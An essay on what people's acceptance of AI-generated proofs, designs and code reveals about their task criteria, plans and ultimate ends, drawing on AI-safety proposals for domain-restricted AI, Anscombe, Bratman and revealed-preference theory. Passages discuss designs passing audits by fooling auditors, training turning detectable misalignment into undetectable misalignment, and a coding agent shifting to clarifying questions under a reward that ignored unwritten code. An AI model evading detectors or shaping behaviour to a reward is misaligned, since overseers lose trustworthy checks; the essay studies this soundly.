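# Task preferences and deeper human ends: what adopting an AI's proofs, designs and code reveals

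## Domain-restricted AI and the record of adopted outputs

People who use an AI system for technical work accept some of its outputs and reject others. For example, a mathematician relies on one proof and discards another, or a programmer merges a patch. Each decision reveals something about what the person wanted from the task, and a long series of decisions may reveal something about what the tasks were for. How much these decisions reveal matters for a group of proposals in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. The proposals are to build systems that are very good at a technical subject but know as little as possible about people. Users of such a system would still accept some outputs and reject others, so their decisions could still reveal something about what they want.

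Suppose an engineering team uses a system of this sort, trained on fluid mechanics, materials and machine parts, to design pumps. Over several months it proposes many pumps, and the team keeps building the quiet, corrosion-resistant ones, even when a louder one costs less or moves more water. These choices make the team's preferences in a pump clear. An outsider could also guess that the pumps are probably for a boat, since salt water corrodes metal and people sleep badly near machinery, though a public aquarium would fit too. But the choices don't show what the boat is for. It could be for marine biologists who want to hear whales, or for a navy that wants its patrols to go unheard.

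Some terms for the parts of this story:

- Adoption is a person's decision to use an AI output. The adoption record is the list of outputs offered, with which ones people adopted and which they did not.
- A task criterion is a property of the output itself for which someone adopts it, such as low noise.
- The instrumental plan is the larger course of action in which the adopted output is a step. Here that is fitting out the boat.
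- An ultimate end is what a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. (Research and patrol may themselves serve something further.)
- A domain-restricted AI is a system that its developers train and use only on a bounded technical subject, keeping information about people out as far as they can.
- A human model is a representation inside an AI of what people want, approve of or will do.

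### Proposals for AI that does not model people

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called his version a "behaviorist genie". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary, a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, one after another. *Behaviorist genie*, an undated article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes one that models minds only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows. The limit covers users, programmers, other AIs and distant civilisations. Many of the expected difficulties with advanced AI seem to arise only if the AI can model minds well, including manipulation of the programmers and simulations of people so detailed that the simulated people could suffer. An AI that understood only material objects and technology might still achieve something decisive.

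One design in the entry would detect internally when a modelling problem was turning into a mind-modelling problem and divert it to the approved models. Another would use known algorithms that do not improve themselves, with human monitors approving each new subject. The detecting design might need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans partly affect, such as an adoption record. A commenter beneath the entry doubts the idea, arguing that nobody would accept so large a loss of usefulness and that a system that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people has a deeper fault that will surface some other way.

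Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) turned the idea into a call for research in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They wanted more practical engineering work on safe AI without human models, since nearly all the practical work they saw took human modelling for granted. They distinguished what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge what they want, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited time. They used "human models" to mean models of these procedures, so a very accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval would count as one. They also argued that if a programming error makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, it seems better for that objective to have been about puzzles than about human preferences.

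Evan Hubinger gave the most concrete recipe, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger does not consider this restriction sufficient, because the model could still create other models that reason about things outside those problems. The strategic drawbacks are that a system that may not reason about humans cannot help with aligning other AI to them, and that its inventions might make dangerous AI easier for others to build.

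Small systems with a restriction this tight already exist. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters trained only on Timoshenko beam theory, a method for calculating how beams bend and shear. It cannot discuss poetry or politics. Its makers wanted reliability and weren't specifically trying to keep it from learning about people, but a model that learns only from physics calculations comes close to what Hubinger had in mind.

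### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI's work. In their example, an AI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up city data, then on some outlandish data, and each time the plans look sensible and come with good arguments and metrics. The question is whether the developers should then build the real system.

They argue that this depends on whether the system has a human model. If it doesn't, the fact that a plan looks good to people is decent evidence that it is good. If it does, the plan draws partly on knowledge about transit and partly on knowledge about what people approve of. The audit cannot help where what people approve of differs from what is good for transit, because the audit also relies on human approval. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of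 the material. They also describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, which makes the audit less independent.

Put like that, the argument is a little too broad. A competent auditor's verdicts ought to track good designs, so some mutual information is welcome. The harmful part is information about the auditor's mistakes, and there is a theorem about it. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who choose which result to report after looking at the data, but the mathematics carries over. Give every candidate design a true quality and an audit score that misses it by an error of scale σ, with large errors as rare as under a bell curve. Let I be the mutual information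 between the choice of design and the audit scores. With the true qualities fixed, the scores vary only through their errors, and the chosen design's average overestimate is at most

σ√(2I).

If the choice is independent of the errors, I is zero and the audit is right on average, however many designs were considered. If someone picks the highest-scoring of m designs, I is at most log m (the natural logarithm) and the overestimate is at most σ√(2 log m). This bound is about 2.1σ for ten designs and 3.7σ for a thousand.

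Suppose the pump team's engineers tend to overlook wear in the seals. A system with no information about the engineers cannot target that blind spot. But if the system and the engineers rely on the same faulty simulation software, their errors will still be correlated, even though the system has no model of people.

### What leaks in, and what rejection does

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a task that looks purely technical reveals something about why humans wanted it done. A transit system is hard to specify without describing its riders, and puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. By the same reasoning, a system asked for a pump can infer that someone wants liquid moved.

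Paul Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, is more sceptical of hiding information. He writes that some leakage "seems inevitable", since human artefacts show how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He allows that moderate leakage might be fine, but compares the general approach to "security through obscurity", because safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting better at finding them out.

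To be useful, a domain-restricted AI also needs some information about what its user wants. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, each with a theory of how the device works. Even this system needs what the paper calls common ground with the user, because the two must discuss the requirements.

The other difficulty is that the audit itself influences which designs are produced. When auditors reject a flawed design, the developers debug the system, and over several rounds the process drifts towards designs that get past the auditors, whether by being good or by fooling them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and think it weaker than the in-loop kind, where the system itself searches for outputs that people will approve. The logarithm in Russo and Zou's bound gives this view some support, since a team that works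 through ten versions, all fixed in advance, cannot inflate its audit results by much. But m has to count every version the process could have ended on, and debugging that responds in detail to each rejection makes m grow quickly.

MacDermott (2025) illustrates the contrast with numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but small changes to a misaligned model are enough to make it pass. If developers discard every system that fails and start again with another idea, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they instead penalise failing the test during training, MacDermott's intuition is that the chance is probably about 10%, because training turns detectable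 misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general lesson. Training on a test can make good systems more common, and that gain may outweigh the damage to the test. Repeated attempts are also not independent. The ideas come from the same community, so every failure should lower one's opinion of those that remain. Rejection is still not harmless, because it exerts a selection pressure. That pressure is usually mild, but its strength depends on what happens to the rejections afterwards.

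### How acceptances travel back

Unlike an audit before release, adoption continues for as long as the system is in use, and a record of users' verdicts on its outputs can feed back into it. Developers may read the logs and adjust the system by hand, or retrain it on the record. Users may also give their verdict in the next request, as when the pump team asks for another design like the last but small enough for a narrower compartment.

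Commercial coding tools already do this at enormous scale. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how acceptances train it through reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Reward is the number that says how good a state or step is in itself. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

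0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy is to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. To follow that policy the model needs some estimate of p, and the three engineers presume that it forms one internally. An estimate of whether a person will say yes is a human model, if a thin one. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

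The same article describes a filter that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in a rival product, GitHub Copilot, in 2022. One of its 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so that choice affected the next output without any retraining.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from slower signals, such as whether its edits stay in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports new versions as often as every five hours. It also reports that the team had to change the reward after Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written.

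Neither tool is a domain-restricted AI, since both constantly deal with users' own code and intentions. But they show how retraining on adoptions affects Kumar and Garrabrant's distinction. Users' verdicts are no longer an outside check once the system is optimised for them, so the outer loop has become an inner one. If the pump team's supplier also retrained its system on adoptions, then even though nobody had ever mentioned a boat, the system's parameters would come to carry a trace of the team's preferences.

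### What "reveals" can mean

The question of whether the team's adoption record reveals what the boat is for can mean several things, and the answer can differ for each.

The record of adopted outputs may not contain enough information to determine the adopters' ends. This depends only on the statistical relation between ends and adoptions, not on who examines the record. If research teams and naval teams would adopt exactly the same pumps, no record of pumps can distinguish them. The end is then not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine it uniquely. Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from value, which is the total reward expected from a state onward, so a pump can have value purely because it leads to a finished boat. Potential shaping, a standard example of non-identifiability, changes the rewards by moving credit between earlier and later steps,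 such as from the boat to the pump, without changing which behaviour is best. Someone who always chooses the best behaviour therefore leaves the same record under the original and the changed rewards.

Suppose that naval teams care slightly more about resistance to shock. The record then contains a clue, and one can ask whether an ideal observer could extract it. The term comes from vision research, where *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* defines an ideal observer as a theoretical device that performs a task optimally, given the available information and some specified constraints. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that using one separates the limits of the data from the inefficiencies of whoever is interpreting them. For the pumps, the task is goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's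 goal from its actions so far. The constraints matter because an ideal observer needs to know something about how navies buy equipment to use the clue about shock.

Information can be present and still out of reach. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the classical measure they contain the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet a realistic reader learns nothing. Their alternative measures information relative to a family V of predictive models that the observer is able to use:

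I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here Y is the thing to predict, such as the boat's purpose, and H_V is the lowest average prediction error that any model in V achieves, first without the record X and then with it. The result is ordinary mutual information if V includes every possible model, but it can be almost zero if V is narrow.

A small V only partly settles whether this particular restricted system would work out the end. The formula uses the best model in the family, as if someone had fitted it on many records labelled "research" or "patrol", but nobody gives the pump system such labels. Even with ample computing power, the system might have no concept of a navy to connect the pattern to, in which case it would learn only to propose quiet, shock-resistant pumps. Whether restriction reliably has that effect is a separate and partly empirical question. In any case, restricting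 the system would not change the log. Xu and colleagues point out that processing can make information usable, as decryption does, and an analyst or general-purpose AI that obtained the pump team's record would bring to it the knowledge that the pump system's developers had left out.

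## Task criteria, plans and ultimate ends

An analyst who worked out that the pump team supplies a navy would have information the pump system lacks, but might still be far from identifying anyone's ultimate end. Navies patrol for further purposes, such as deterring smugglers, and people want smugglers deterred for further reasons. Before asking how much of such a chain a record of adoptions reveals, it helps to know what the links are and what it would mean for the chain to stop.

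### Chains of "for the sake of"

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with a chain of crafts. People make bridles for the sake of riding, and soldiers ride for the sake of strategy, which aims at victory. Later he sorts ends into grades. People choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue for their own sake and also because they expect to be happy through them. He thinks nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else.

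Honour is hard to classify as an ultimate end because people want it both for its own sake and as a means to other things. The simplest solution is to classify desires, rather than their objects, as ultimate or instrumental. Someone's desire for honour can then be partly ultimate and partly instrumental. Aristotle's test for the ultimate part is whether the person would still choose honour if nothing resulted from it.

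Task criteria and instrumental plans need tests as well:

- A property is a task criterion if the person would have been less inclined to adopt an otherwise identical output that lacked it. If every quiet pump happened to be blue, blueness would run all through the record without being a criterion. The property may concern how the output fits its surroundings, like a patch's compatibility with existing code, as long as someone could check it without knowing the adopter's purposes.
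- An output belongs to an instrumental plan if the person has settled on the plan and is using the output to carry it out.

Aristotle also argues that the chains have to stop. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". He seems to conclude that there is a single chief good. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, criticises this proof, and the usual complaint is about the order of two quantifiers. "For every chain there is an end at which it stops" does not imply "there is an end at which every chain stops", just as the fact that every river runs into some body of water doesn't give all rivers the same one. (Aristotle is more careful than his reputation here. He puts the claim as a conditional, and a few chapters later he allows that there may be several ends.)

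The regress argument also does not account for loops. A programmer might take contracts to pay for a workshop and want the workshop to take contracts. Aristotle's own test still works here, since one can ask which of the two the programmer would keep if it no longer brought the other.

A person may have many ultimate ends, and the AI outputs they adopt need not all serve the same one. For example, a mathematician may use one AI-written proof to finish a paper, another to help a student and a third out of curiosity.

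### One action, several descriptions

In Anscombe's best-known example, which also involves a pump, a man moves his arm up and down, working a pump that fills the drinking-water cistern of a house. Someone else has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better people will take power when they die. He has told the man at the pump all of this.

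Asked why he is moving his arm, the man can say that he is pumping, that he is pumping to replenish the water supply, and that he is replenishing it to poison the inhabitants. For Anscombe this is one action with four descriptions, labelled A to D. Each description after the first gives an intention in the action as previously described. Michael Thompson's entry on her in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) adds that the questions can often continue into the future. The answer "To get good people into government" no longer describes anything the man is now doing, only the intention with which he acts. He would reason from the end back to the means, and the answers come in the reverse order.

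An adoption works the same way. "Choosing the quiet pump", "fitting out the boat" and "getting ready to record whales" can all describe one decision by one engineer. The criterion, the plan and the end therefore share a single entry in the record, and the descriptions differ in how much of the decision's context they include.

Many true descriptions of an action don't belong in the series. The passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* mentions that the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm and that the man's moving arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery. If the man doesn't know he is making the rhythm, it makes no sense to ask what he is making it for. Similarly, a programmer who merges a patch may slow down a stranger's software every night for a year, even though that was no part of the patch's purpose.

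Anscombe then changes the case. The man now knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His arm movements, the water and the deaths are the same as before, but if he is telling the truth, he intends only to supply water. Anscombe asks whether a person can settle what they intend just by saying so. The man's story would be easier to believe if he had pumped every morning for years before anyone poisoned the source. That longer record would be evidence of what he intends, a question that watching him pump this morning could not answer.

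She also says that one can keep asking what somebody wants a thing for until they say what is desirable about it, after which the question has no further use. This is a good criterion for identifying an ultimate end in an interview, but it can't be applied to a list of accepted pumps, which contains no answers to "what for?". Answers given in an interview can also be wrong. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, raises the case of self-deception, where someone acts intentionally while being wrong about why, and sees no way for Anscombe's account to avoid it. Anyone who checks an inference from an adoption record against what the adopters say about themselves is therefore checking it against a second fallible source.

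### Plans with gaps in them

Much planning lies between wanting a quiet pump and caring about the whales, and the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gives the standard account of planning. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans. People plan in advance because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their future selves. A review of his later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists what he thinks rationality requires of planners. They need a special reason to abandon a plan they have adopted. They may start with a sketch, but must fill it in with workable subsidiary plans when the time comes. Their plans must be possible to carry out together and consistent with their beliefs about the world.

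The result is a hierarchy, in which "build the boat" contains "install the pumps", which contains "pick a pump for the forward compartment". A design system is useful when the upper parts are settled and the lower ones are still blank. The settled parts then limit which options the team will accept. If the forward compartment is 40 centimetres wide, the team will reject every wider pump, and its choices will look like a strong preference for narrow pumps, although nobody on the team cares about width itself. Narrowness is still a task criterion by the test above, but the reason for it is a bulkhead that somebody drew months earlier.

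This account allows people to adopt a plan before choosing the ultimate end it will serve. An institute might commission a quiet boat before deciding whether to study whales with it or charter it to people who do. A mathematician might have an AI prove many lemmas because someone is bound to need them. An analyst would find no purpose behind these adoptions, because nobody has chosen one yet. The purpose can also change while the plan stays the same. If the institute loses its grant and a navy takes over the contract, the shipyard may well keep using the same drawings and buy the same pumps.

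Some adoptions don't belong to a settled plan even in this loose sense. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but tries for both anyway and hits one. The player hit it intentionally, yet a rational player could not have intended to hit each target, because those two intentions could not both succeed. Engineers do something similar when they build prototypes of two rival pumps for one compartment, which are recorded as two adoptions even though the plan has room for only one pump.

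### Near or remote, means or end

It is tempting to treat "the immediate preference" and "the instrumental preference" as the same thing. They come from two different contrasts. One is about position in a chain, near the output or far from it. The other is about whether a person wants something as a means or for itself. All four combinations occur:

| | As a means | For its own sake |
|---|---|---|
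| Near the output | A lemma that a mathematician needs for the next theorem | An elegant proof that a mathematician enjoys |
| Remote from it | The fee a shipyard will earn on delivery | Knowing how whales communicate |

Suppose an AI offers two correct proofs of a theorem, one a long check of cases and the other a short argument that makes the result look inevitable. A mathematician who chooses the second because it is beautiful is using elegance as the criterion. Having and understanding an elegant proof is also the ultimate end, because the mathematician wants it for its own sake.

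Aristotle uses a related contrast to show that different inquiries need different degrees of precision. A carpenter investigates the right angle as far as it is useful for the work, while a geometer wants to know what it is. John Dewey, in the chapter *Educational Values*, writes that people ought at some time to appreciate even arithmetic for its own sake, and he thinks those who never have are worse at using it as a tool. One person can thus want something both for its use and for its own sake, and the two can even support each other.

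An AI without a model of people might still learn more than shallow things. If a mathematician values elegance for its own sake, a system that learned to produce elegant proofs would have learned one of her ultimate ends, though nothing in the system would mark it as ultimate. Another mathematician might prefer the same proofs because elegant arguments are easier to reuse. As long as elegance and reusability go together, the system would serve both mathematicians equally well and could not distinguish between them.

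### What choice alone can reveal

Economists have a theory that seems to infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 to describe how consumers behave without relying on utility, which nobody can observe. As the economist Nuno Martins explains, one starts with observed choices, checks whether they violate certain axioms and then infers the preference behind them. The central axiom is that someone who picks x when y is on offer will not pick y on another occasion when x is on offer. If a team picks one output from every possible pair and trio in a finite collection, and its choices never violate this axiom, they fit exactly one ranking of the outputs.

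This identification result is useful to anyone who wants to learn which outputs people prefer. But the ranking covers only pumps, not boats or whales, and even the criteria have to be inferred from what the high-ranked pumps have in common.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) attacked the step from choice to preference. People often follow a rule when they choose, such as one of cooperation that benefits everyone, and then their behaviour doesn't show how they privately rank the results. A maintainer who merges every patch that two colleagues have approved may dislike some of them. Sen also objected to judging consistency from the choices alone. In an example he gave later, a polite guest declines an apple when it is the last one in the bowl, but takes that same apple when there is another. This violates the axiom, yet anyone who knows about manners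 can see that the guest has been consistent.

The other main objection concerns belief. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference and were wrong to think that testable theories must avoid subjective states. Elsewhere he gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. Romeo chose death when life with Juliet was available, but nobody would conclude that he preferred death to life with her.

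A little notation shows how much depends on belief. Let P(o | a) be the chance that, in the chooser's opinion, adopting output a leads to outcome o, and let U(o) be how much the chooser wants that outcome. In the usual model, the person adopts a over b when

Σ P(o | a) U(o) > Σ P(o | b) U(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes. An observer sees only which side was larger. Now take any U at all, provided the person wants some outcomes more than others. If the person believes that a leads to the best outcome and b to the worst, adopting a is the rational choice. So a choice with no information about beliefs doesn't rule out a single end, apart from not caring about anything. It is only when P is at least roughly known that the choice begins to constrain U.

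*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin) describes a modern version of the theory whose supporters don't deny that people have motives and thought processes. They use "preference" for a pattern in behaviour, so complaints about hidden motives don't apply. They can also redescribe Romeo's options as he saw them, as death or life without Juliet, but this brings belief back in. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), which opposes the theory's revival, discusses the argument from belief together with an argument from causality. Preferences are supposed to help explain why people choose as they do, and it is hard to see how a pattern made up of choices could explain the choices in it.

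In the modern version, preferring quiet pumps just means regularly choosing them. An adoption record then reveals the preference by definition, but it doesn't show what the quiet is for, which is what matters here.

In Anscombe's example, a shopper goes round a store with a list while a detective follows, writing down whatever the shopper puts in the basket. The two lists may be identical, but if the shopper picks up margarine by mistake, the error is in the shopping and the detective's list is still correct. An adoption record is like the detective's list. If somebody merges a buggy patch only because a faulty test passed, the record of the merge is accurate, but anyone who reads it as a shopping list will wrongly conclude that the person wanted the bug.

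The belief objection is usually weaker for task criteria than for remote ends. Engineers can measure a pump's noise on a bench and outsiders can see the results, so beliefs about task criteria are often easy to identify. Beliefs about remote consequences are harder to identify because they usually aren't written down. The pump team may think that cutting the noise by ten decibels will bring the whales closer, or that it will impress a funding committee.

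### Ends that change on the way

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey argues that ends arise within activity. He rejects the assumption made so far, that the ultimate end is fixed, whether or not an observer can find it. People first throw and shoot with no particular purpose, notice that they like some of the results, and only then set up targets, which make the shooting more interesting. A sailor heads for a harbour, and the next voyage starts from there. Dewey calls ends "redirecting pivots in action". He also argues that a wish becomes an aim only once someone has worked out the means. People had long wished for light without oil or friction, but Dewey says this remained a dream until Edison studied how such light occurs and assembled the means to produce it.

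If he is right, an AI's outputs can help create the ends that an analyst later infers from the record. Suppose the pump team wanted quiet pumps so that the crew could sleep, and the system designed one so quiet that underwater recording became feasible. Someone on the team then became interested in whales. The later adoptions serve that interest, but it would be a mistake to attribute the earlier ones to it.

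Dewey does, however, think that conduct can reveal ends. McDonald quotes him as holding that how much someone values an end is measured by the care they devote to the means, not by what they say about it. On this view, a team's months of rejecting slightly noisy pumps are better evidence of what it values than its mission statement. His argument also preserves the distinction between means and ends. Even if a person's ends change every year, one can still ask which things they would want on any given day even if those things led to nothing else.

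The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence for a more unsettling possibility, that people often make up their preferences while someone is asking for them. One of the experiments took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
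- The long shot offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Economists who expected the effect to disappear repeated the experiment with better incentives and tighter controls, but the effect mostly persisted.

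In another study, researchers described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues argue that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they balance one quantity against another, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is such an easy reason to give. Adopting an AI's work is a choice, so if the effect carries over to technical work, a record of merged patches will make programmers seem to care more about passing tests, relative to readability or speed, than they would if they set the trade-offs themselves.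 It isn't obvious that either method shows their true preferences.

Only some of this should worry someone who studies adoption records. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it applies more to a new kind of reactor than to a replacement valve. The reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. An engineering team that has to operate the pumps it chooses works under some of the same conditions. Simon and colleagues (2008) also found that the shifts in preference that occur during a decision are short-lived. They had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Shifts that vary from one decision to the next should partly cancel out over a long record, but a bias that favours the most prominent criterion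 every time will not.

Another reply doesn't depend on preferences being stable. Once a team has settled on a plan, the plan constrains later decisions, even if the preference behind it was formed in one afternoon's meeting. If a boat's hull has been cut and the contract names a delivery date, the team would need a special reason to change the plan. Someone who has seen the drawings can predict quite well which pump the team will choose next without knowing whether the boat's purpose is fixed, forgotten or still under discussion. Because a stable plan is enough to make such predictions possible, success in predicting what people adopt is poor evidence of having found an ultimate end.

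### When a group adopts

Groups adopt most pumps and a lot of code, and their members may have different ends. In Anscombe's story, the poisoner wants a better government and the man at the pump may want only his wages, but both help get the water to the cistern. The pump team could include a biologist who cares about whales, an investor who cares about the return and an apprentice who likes well-made machines, all voting for the same design.

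Bratman's theory helps explain this. Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his essays, stresses that plans serve mainly to coordinate, including between people. The members need to agree on the boat, the budget and the delivery date, but not on why any of it is worth doing, and they may get on better if they never discuss that. A group's record may therefore be quite informative about its plan but much less so about its members' ends.

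Sometimes a team's record of adopted designs doesn't even reveal a ranking. Suppose three members vote on pumps A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the team adopts A over B, B over C, and C over A. The team's choices form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent.

The problem extends beyond voting. Bossert and Sprumont (2013) proved that every choice function, meaning any rule that assigns a choice to each set of options, can arise from a game in which players with consistent preferences move in turn and reason backwards from the possible results. Li and Tang (2017) extended this to random choice rules. An analyst who knows nothing about how a group decides can therefore explain any record of choices this way, so the explanation carries no information. Knowing the procedure makes inference possible, for example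 knowing that the engineers draw up a shortlist and the investor picks from it. Nishimura (2014) studies when observations of players' joint choices can show whether each player is acting on a consistent preference, and what those preferences are.

An ultimate end, as defined here, belongs to a person, so even a complete answer would be a list of people and what each of them wants. The biologist and the investor each have an ultimate end, but the team as a whole may want nothing for its own sake, in which case no record could reveal such an end.

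## What adopting one proof, design or patch reveals

The smallest entry in an adoption record is one decision about one offer. Suppose the pump system proposes three pumps and the team builds one of them. The chosen pump probably did at least as well as the other two by whatever standard the team was using. This isn't certain, because people misread data sheets and pick more or less at random between options they find almost equally good. Models of choice therefore allow for some noise.

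### How much information one choice carries

Let S be the set of options and u(x) the score that the chooser gives to option x. In the logit model, the probability of choosing x is

P(x | S) = exp(β u(x)) / Σ exp(β u(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y in S. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best. The model is common in economics, psychology and reward learning, the field in which machines infer what people want from how they behave. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for it. Take someone whose choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available score. Among all the probability distributions that fit this description, the logit formula assumes the least.

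Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a choice is evidence only about differences between scores. A team may dislike all three pumps and still build one. β and u appear in the formula only as a product, so an observer of one choice can't tell someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares a little but chooses carefully.

However carefully someone chooses, a choice among k options reveals on average at most log₂(k) bits about their ends. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Accepting or rejecting one output therefore reveals at most 1 bit on average, and picking one design out of ten reveals at most about 3.3. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely purposes takes about 10 bits, so accepting a single output cannot do it.

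Most decisions carry less information than the limit, because predictable decisions carry little and people accept much of what AI systems produce. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that programmers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers either merge or close. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the requests in the study. To an observer who knew only that rate, the outcome of one more request would carry at most 0.64 bits.

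Noise reduces the figure further. Suppose an analyst thinks the pump team is equally likely to care more about quietness or low price, and then sees it choose between a quiet, expensive pump and a loud, cheap one. If the preferred pump scores one point higher and β is 1, the team picks it 73% of the time, and the choice gives the analyst only 0.16 bits of information about the team's priority. If β is 3, the team picks it 95% of the time, and the choice gives about 0.7 bits.

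The limit applies only to the choice. The earlier request also carries information, and a comment in the margin can contain far more than one bit. The limit is an average, so an unexpected choice can provide more than log₂(k) bits, as long as expected choices provide less.

### The options behind the choice

The formula depends on S, which an adoption record can misrepresent. When a system offers a single output, the person still chooses between using it and not using it. Not using it might mean doing without, doing the work by hand or waiting for a better offer, and acceptance means something different in each case.

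Jeon and colleagues use a robot's off switch to show that a choice can have an unstated alternative. Someone who presses the switch chooses stopping over whatever the robot was about to do, and someone who leaves it alone makes the opposite choice. They add that the kind of response is also a choice. A person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its movement probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough. Similarly, a maintainer who closes a patch could have asked for changes or fixed it personally, so closing it may show that they didn't think the patch was worth repairing.

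A comparison also doesn't show whether a person values what the options have in common. In one of their illustrations, a person compares two routes for a robot, one of which crosses a rug. Choosing the other route shows that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but not whether they want it to reach its destination, because both routes end there. Similarly, all three of the pump team's options move water, so the choice among them doesn't show that the team wants water moved, which is the main reason for having a pump. Comparing the same purchase with buying no pump does show that moving the water was worth the price to them.

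An observer who misjudges which options a person considered can badly misread that person's preferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a liking for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

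To measure such effects, they simulated a person demonstrating a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferring the person's preferences while assuming the wrong set of possible routes. They tested five kinds of wrong set, with 24 cases of each, and recorded how much worse the robot later behaved than it would have with the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of the kinds but 2.06 for the fifth, where the worst case reached 24.7.

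That worst kind arises when the person's set and the robot's assumed set each contain routes that the other lacks, and the best route is only in the robot's set. The person's pick can then be the worst route in the robot's set, which leads the robot to conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they want. An adoption log can easily meet these conditions, because it may include a tenth design that nobody scrolled down to and leave out a rival supplier's pump that everyone in the room had in mind.

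Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss from confusing two sets of options is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. When the best route was available to the person and the robot's only mistake was to assume extra options, the mistake helped slightly. They suggest that designers might therefore err towards assuming too many options. But the peanut robot also assumed too many, and it went wrong because the shopper never considered the better packet.

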